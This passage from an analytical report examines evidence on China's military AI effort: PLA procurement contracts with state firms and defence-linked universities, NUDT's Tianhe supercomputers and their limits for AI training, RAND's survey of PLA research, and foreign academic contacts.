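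1,560 organisations won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations. Eleven of the top 15 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a network of state research institutes, won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. Three of the Seven Sons were also in the top 15: Northwestern Polytechnical, Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology.

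Each of the Seven Sons won at least one contract, and together they won 114. That is 27 per cent of the 423 contracts that went to research institutions, but only about 4 per cent of all the notices. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, Harbin Engineering ten and Nanjing University of Science and Technology nine.

The contract titles give a better idea of the work than the totals do. Northwestern Polytechnical won almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm", and about $167,000 for a decision and control system that combines people and machines. Harbin Engineering was to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of underwater drones that keeps its own formation. These applied projects have an obvious military customer and are the best public evidence that the Seven Sons do AI work for the PLA. The contracts show what the universities agreed to deliver, but they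 don't show whether the swarm model worked or ever reached a submarine unit.

The contracts also show the limits of judging a university by its rating in the Tracker. Of the 51 universities with at least two awards, ASPI rated 29 high or very high risk and 14 medium or low, and had no entry for the other eight. East China Normal University, which ASPI rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles perceive their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the Tracker, won one for hardware to test cooperative navigation by swarms. Tsinghua won seven and Shanghai Jiao Tong University 15, more than either Harbin Engineering or Nanjing University of Science and Technology.

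### State firms and newer private suppliers

Of the study's 338 repeat winners, 243 were what McFaul and colleagues call "nontraditional vendors", firms that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state firms or the research institutions. Two-thirds had started after 2010, and most were small.

By value the picture is very different:

| Type of supplier | Number | Known value of contracts | Average contract | Contracts with no value given |
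|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Private and other non-state firms | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

State companies received about 63 per cent of the known spending but made up only 12 per cent of the suppliers. The PLA may buy many small items from newer firms and leave the larger systems to the arms conglomerates, which would explain the difference. Counting contracts alone could therefore exaggerate the role of private firms in China's military AI, while looking only at the top 15 could understate it.

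Many of the 243 "private" companies almost certainly had indirect ties to the state, according to the study, which relied on what companies said about themselves. iFlytek Digital, which won the most contracts, with 20, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among its eventual owners. Sichuan Tengden, which sold the Rocket Force a combat drone, is one of the first known non-state firms to supply the PLA with a complete military system. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily. Tengden looks like a success for military–civil fusion, but it is a poor example of an outside start-up entering the defence market.

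McFaul and colleagues found the success rates somewhat encouraging about competition. Non-state firms and research institutions each won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, against 63 per cent for state firms. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice and each notice names at most three bidders. It therefore leaves out firms that bid repeatedly and never won, which would probably know most about the barriers.

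On the public record, the PLA buys more AI-related research and development from state companies' laboratories than from universities. The company laboratories won 121 of the contracts, worth $132.9 million, about three times the known total for all universities and other research institutions. Many university contracts have no stated value, but even if those were worth the average, that total would rise only to about $68 million.

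### Chip requests and hidden spending

A request for equipment is weaker evidence than an award notice, which at least shows that a buyer settled on a supplier. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that university laboratories were seeking Nvidia chips, the American processors that many researchers use to train AI models. Such requests are good evidence of what a laboratory wants, and perhaps of what it cannot easily get from Chinese makers. Showing that the chips arrived would take a delivery record or a paper reporting experiments run on them.

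The Georgetown study could use only public notices, which were a small fraction of even the military's unclassified procurement documents. The PLA can also give the winner of a public tender further work by invitation or through a single-source contract. Such contracts probably favour the state arms companies and the universities with the highest security credentials, so the public data may well exaggerate the newcomers' share. NUDT's work is even harder to trace in procurement data because its officers can be ordered to do research without a tender.

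The Commission does not publish what it spends on grants, and the mining university's project entry gives no sum. At the average value for research institutions, the Seven Sons' 114 public AI contracts would be worth roughly $18 million over two years, or $9 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of what their defence research as a whole cost in 2016, which was around 7 billion yuan, or about $1 billion. Either AI is a very small part of what the Seven Sons do for the military, or most of the money for it comes through grants, ministry funds and classified contracts that are not publicly announced. The second explanation seems much more likely, given how many of their contracts are for algorithms and unmanned systems, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

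## Supercomputers, published AI research and foreign contacts

Papers and public demonstrations sometimes show whether a project worked, which contracts and grants rarely do. NUDT's supercomputers were for years the best-documented part of its work.

### The Tianhe supercomputers

NUDT designed and built all the machines in the Tianhe ("Sky River") series. In February 2024 the trade publication The Next Platform traced their history and tried to work out the newest one's design. The speeds below are for Linpack, a standard test in which a computer solves a large set of equations. A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops.

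| Machine | Year | Main source of computing power | Linpack speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1 | 2009 | AMD graphics chips | 0.56 |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | Nvidia graphics chips | 2.57 |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Intel accelerators | 33.9 |
| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | NUDT's Matrix-2000 accelerators | 61.4 |
| Tianhe-3 | Unveiled 2023 | NUDT's MT-3000 processors | About 1,570 (rumoured) |

Tianhe-1A led the TOP500, the twice-yearly world ranking of supercomputers, in November 2010, and Tianhe-2 held first place from 2013 to 2016. Tianhe-2 cost about $390 million and was twice as fast as Titan, a leading American machine. Both Tianhe machines relied on American chips. NUDT mainly contributed the overall design and the interconnect, the network that lets thousands of processors work on one problem.

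In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put NUDT and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List because it believed that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 were being used in nuclear weapons work. NUDT could no longer get the Intel accelerators and turned to its own Matrix-2000, which it unveiled that July. Designing such a chip takes years, so NUDT had probably started before the ban, which slowed the university down but also gave it a strong reason to finish the chip. The upgraded Tianhe-2 entered the TOP500 ranking in fourth place in 2018. It was nearly twice as fast as the original, though it still used ordinary Intel processors alongside the Chinese accelerators.

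All of the Seven Sons are now on the Entity List too. The Commerce Department listed Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical in 2001, the two Harbin universities in June 2020, and the other three in December 2020. In October 2022 it extended the rules for NUDT and some other listed bodies to many foreign-made chips produced with American technology. The first two listings came long before military AI was a major concern, so one can infer little about a university's AI work from its listing. The list restricts exports, so much open research with these universities remains legal.

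### What is known about Tianhe-3

NUDT has published very little about its newest supercomputer as a whole but a lot about its chip, the MT-3000. The chip combines 16 general-purpose processor cores with 1,536 accelerator cores, which do most of the arithmetic. NUDT's researchers tested a prototype with 1,024 of the chips. It had a theoretical peak of nearly 12 petaflops and reached about 80 per cent of that on the Linpack benchmark, a good result for a new design. The chip's factory and manufacturing process are not public. The Next Platform guessed that the maker was SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

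Estimates of the full machine's size vary widely. The Next Platform used rumoured speeds to calculate that Tianhe-3 would need about 160,000 MT-3000 chips and would have a peak of roughly 2 exaflops. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper by scientists who ran simulations on the machine, gives a peak of 1.6 exaflops and "more than 110,000 nodes", with one chip in each. At the chip speed given in the paper, that peak would require nearly 140,000 nodes. The paper is better evidence than the rumours, but the exact number of nodes remains uncertain.

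Even the location of Tianhe-3 is uncertain. The computing specialist Glenn Lockwood treats it as the same machine as Tianhe Xingyi, a system unveiled in Guangzhou in December 2023. Press reports at the time said that Xingyi was only twice as fast as Tianhe-2A, or about 200 petaflops at peak. The Next Platform attributed that claim to a translation error, but it also found a procurement notice that described an MT-3000 system in Tianjin as the only one available in China. There may be two machines, a very large one in Tianjin and a smaller one in Guangzhou, in which case the press reports could have been right. Lockwood says Xingyi was upgraded in 2025, but the technical details are not public.

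Some known uses of these machines are civilian. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* simulated how the steel of a nuclear reactor's pressure vessel behaves over years, and the Tianjin notice came from a customer who wanted to buy computing time. The use of a Tianhe machine therefore doesn't show that a paper is military research or that it came from NUDT.

LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, took first place in the public TOP500 ranking in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops, the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017. It is not part of NUDT's Tianhe series, but Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) credits a team under the university's professor Lu Yutong, who had earlier helped design Tianhe-2 at NUDT. The military university's expertise has evidently spread to civilian institutions, though LineShine's speed does not show what NUDT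 can build today.

LineShine was still first in the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in November. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists 18 Chinese systems in the ranking and 163 American ones. The gap is misleading because operators choose whether to submit results, and China had kept its largest machines out of the ranking for years.

### Why a fast supercomputer may be poor at AI

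Training a large AI model means splitting the work among thousands of processors. Each holds part of the model in memory, does a huge number of multiplications on a batch of data, and exchanges results with the others before the next step. If the memory or the network is slow, the processors sit idle. Training also works well with less precise 16-bit numbers, whereas Linpack uses 64-bit ones. Specialised AI chips are many times faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

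LineShine came first on Linpack, a scientific computing test, but fourth on a test that allows lower precision and is closer to AI work. It ranked lower on the second test because it has no dedicated low-precision accelerators. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that it reached 7.92 exaflops on that test, 3.6 times its Linpack speed. El Capitan, the American machine it displaced from first place on Linpack, reached 16.7 exaflops, 9.2 times its own Linpack speed.

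NUDT's MT-3000 has a similar weakness. *RATrain* (2026), a paper about training language models on it, measured the four clusters of accelerator cores on each chip. Each cluster can in theory do about 8.1 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, but it has only 20 gigabytes of memory for training, and data moves between clusters at about 3.7 gigabytes per second. To work around these limits, the researchers developed software that plans where to keep each part of the model and when to move it. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) addresses running a trained language model on the new Tianhe system.

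With four clusters, each of Tianhe-3's MT-3000 chips can perform about 32 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, around a tenth of what Nvidia advertised for its A100 in 2020. On paper, 110,000 MT-3000s would equal about 11,000 A100s, and 160,000 would equal fewer than 17,000. That is enough to train useful models, but the largest commercial data centres have hundreds of thousands of much newer chips. Tianhe-3 was probably among the world's best machines for simulating weapons or aircraft when it appeared, but mediocre for training frontier AI.

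The estimate leaves out whatever the 2025 upgrade added and other computing power the PLA can use, such as commercial cloud services or the Nvidia chips that university laboratories were seeking in 2026. Nobody outside China has a reliable public figure for the military's total AI computing capacity.

### Drone swarms and decision aids

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the broadest recent survey of the PLA's AI research. It covers more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press, as well as the publications of NUDT's College of Intelligence Science.

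Most of the research was about the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Papers dealt with spotting small drones, recognising radar jamming, tracking ships, planning missile paths and dividing targets among a swarm. Much less of the research was about logistics.

The choice of journals partly explains this result, since they include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Modern Defense Technology* and *Electronic Information Warfare Technology*, which would be expected to publish papers about weapons. Wang and colleagues argue that the sample is representative because its themes match the PLA's stated goals, but a sample chosen partly from weapons journals would match those goals anyway. The researchers could also read only the abstracts of some articles, and they did not record who had funded the work. The survey is useful for identifying the problems that PLA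 researchers are working on, but it is unreliable evidence of how the PLA divides its effort.

The most concrete example is NUDT's work on drone swarms, which aims to let one person direct a large group of drones without steering each one. NUDT's researchers wrote control algorithms and tested them on real aircraft. In January 2026 CCTV reported that a single operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in precise formations and divided jobs such as watching several targets at once.

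This goes beyond a computer simulation, but it is still a demonstration reported by state television. The division of tasks is the more interesting part of NUDT's result, because civilian light shows already fly thousands of drones in formation, usually on routes planned in advance. Its military value depends on whether the drones can still divide tasks when an enemy jams their radio links or shoots some of them down. Wang and colleagues reviewed the research literature and concluded that swarming was still under development. Many of the papers they read were about keeping drones in contact with each other, which suggests that the PLA has not solved that problem.

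Command decision support is further from use, at least on the public record. Researchers have proposed software to plan fire, deploy forces and schedule missions across land, sea and air. Some work with wargames, where every unit's position is available as data and the rules are fixed. A program that predicts the course of a wargame well may do much worse in a real battle, where reports can be missing or false. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or get several machines to fight together, but no evidence of concrete use.

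The clearest evidence of routine use comes from warehouses, where army, navy and air force units have reported using AI to manage stores and send out equipment faster. More ambitious ideas for logistics are some way off. Tang Xueqin and colleagues at the engineering university of the PLA's logistics force suggested that humanoid robots could carry supplies and repair equipment at the front, but wrote that energy supply, movement control and unreliable algorithms were still obstacles.

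Secrecy could account for some of this pattern, since the PLA has little reason to hide a smart warehouse and good reason to hide a working targeting system. The public record does not show such a system in use, but that does not prove the PLA lacks one.

### What PLA authors say about AI's limits

Chinese military writers are often frank about the obstacles. A common complaint in the RAND survey is the lack of real data. China has not fought a major war for decades, and there are few good recordings of air combat or the underwater environment for a model to learn from. Researchers suggest collecting more data in exercises, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples. However, a model trained on artificial data will learn any mistakes in the simulator.

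The officers who would use the systems are another worry. The PLA has long criticised some commanders for the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently. Such officers would also be badly placed to notice when an AI system's assessment is wrong. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argued that users must understand AI's limits and that the military needs clear lines of responsibility, because a model cannot be held to account.

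These articles usually recommend better education, including standard AI courses and a library of case studies. In 2026, NUDT itself proposed a graduate AI course centred on preparing for war, which would train future officers and engineers to start from a military problem instead of a general technique. The proposal suggests that NUDT thinks its graduates lack this skill. If the university adopts the course, the results will take years to appear.

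PLA authors also expect an enemy to attack the AI itself by feeding it false signals, maps and videos, hiding backdoors in the software, or striking the computing centres and power plants that run it. Others warn of hallucinations, in which a model makes things up, and of "information cocoons", in which commanders see only what the system selects for them. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 articles from the PLA's official newspaper and found similar concerns about malfunctions, biased data and manipulation. Since the two reviews drew on partly different material, these worries are probably common in the PLA.

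The articles that Wang and colleagues read contained little about subjects such as AI escaping human control, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the risk of escalation. In one exception, Shi Haiming and two NUDT colleagues warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons could start an arms race and make military intervention easier, though their example was an unnamed "hegemonic country", which almost certainly means the United States. The PLA may have little interest in these subjects, but it may also discuss them in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts.

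### Contacts with foreign universities

Before he built the Tracker, Joske estimated in a 2018 report for ASPI, *Picking Flowers, Making Honey*, that the PLA had sponsored more than 2,500 military scientists and engineers to study or work at foreign universities between 2007 and 2017. Some hid their military affiliation, for instance by naming institutes that did not exist, so a university that checked only the employer listed on an application could easily have missed them.

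The figure of 2,500 comes from a period that is now over. Since 2020 the United States has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military–civil fusion, and other governments have tightened their screening. The 2,500 were also spread across many sciences, so the figure is not a count of people who learned AI abroad.

In August 2026, the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute published *The Global Footprint of China's Defense Labs*. While compiling its directory of defence key laboratories, the institute had found many references to foreign visitors, joint research and conferences, and it turned them into a separate dataset. The dataset covers 131 events between 2015 and 2025, which produced 713 contacts with 427 foreign institutions. American institutions accounted for 204 of the contacts, or 29 per cent.

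The larger totals are a poor measure of how much knowledge changed hands, because they include both professors who gave one talk and universities that ran joint research centres for years. Nearly half of the events were conferences, and a single conference can produce a contact for every foreign institution that took part. There were on average more than five contacts per event but fewer than two per institution, so many of the 427 institutions may have appeared only once.

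The report has important caveats. The institute gathered the data incidentally, so the dataset is incomplete and cannot show whether contacts are rising or falling. Much of it comes from Chinese laboratories' own statements, which the institute did not verify, and a laboratory may exaggerate its foreign connections to look more prestigious. Inclusion in the dataset does not prove wrongdoing. The institute still calls such contacts "at the very least problematic", but a list of conference visits cannot support so strong a judgement.

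Some individual cases are more worrying than the totals. Greene reported in *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing* that the University of Sydney had the fourth-highest number of contacts, with work on antennas and on protecting communications from jamming. The University of New South Wales, which teaches Australia's officer cadets, appeared in the report for joint work on ballistics. Greene also lists hypersonic propulsion, submarine acoustics and advanced chipmaking among the sensitive subjects. AI is not on the list, and the nearest example is the Australian National University's part in a 2024 conference on autonomous unmanned systems. The University of Sydney said that its researchers followed the law and that it would review the report.

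### Security and open research

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, its investigation of Pentagon-funded research with China, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accepts that academic freedom matters but argues that open science depends on trust and transparency on both sides. The committee considers the exchange unequal because Chinese institutions serve the state's military and economic goals. NUDT's silence about Tianhe-3 is a small example of that imbalance, although its researchers did publish the chip's design.

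Defenders of cooperation point to what other countries gain from it. Carolyn Evans, who chairs Universities Australia, told journalists in August 2026 that Australia "should always research with China", and that China's investment in laboratories and scientists would shock most Australians. She admitted that universities had sometimes been naive and that a few researchers had probably been "a little bit silly", but saw no national emergency. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) quoted experts who expected a longer Pentagon blacklist to harm American research. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but ending cooperation does harm the other country's research where the Chinese partner is the stronger one.

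Much of the disagreement comes from treating all contact as the same. NUDT can read a published paper whether or not an Australian helped to write it, so banning co-authorship of open, theoretical work protects little. Training a scientist, sharing unpublished data or giving access to special equipment passes on knowledge that a paper does not contain, so these contacts are the most worth restricting. The security case for restricting contact is strong for a defence key laboratory working on jamming or target recognition, even at an early stage of research, but much weaker for a conference with public talks.

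Restrictions also make China's military research harder to follow. The RAND survey, the laboratory directory and the best figures on Tianhe-3 all depend on Chinese scientists publishing their work, and foreign colleagues who meet those scientists can often judge its quality better than an analyst with a database.
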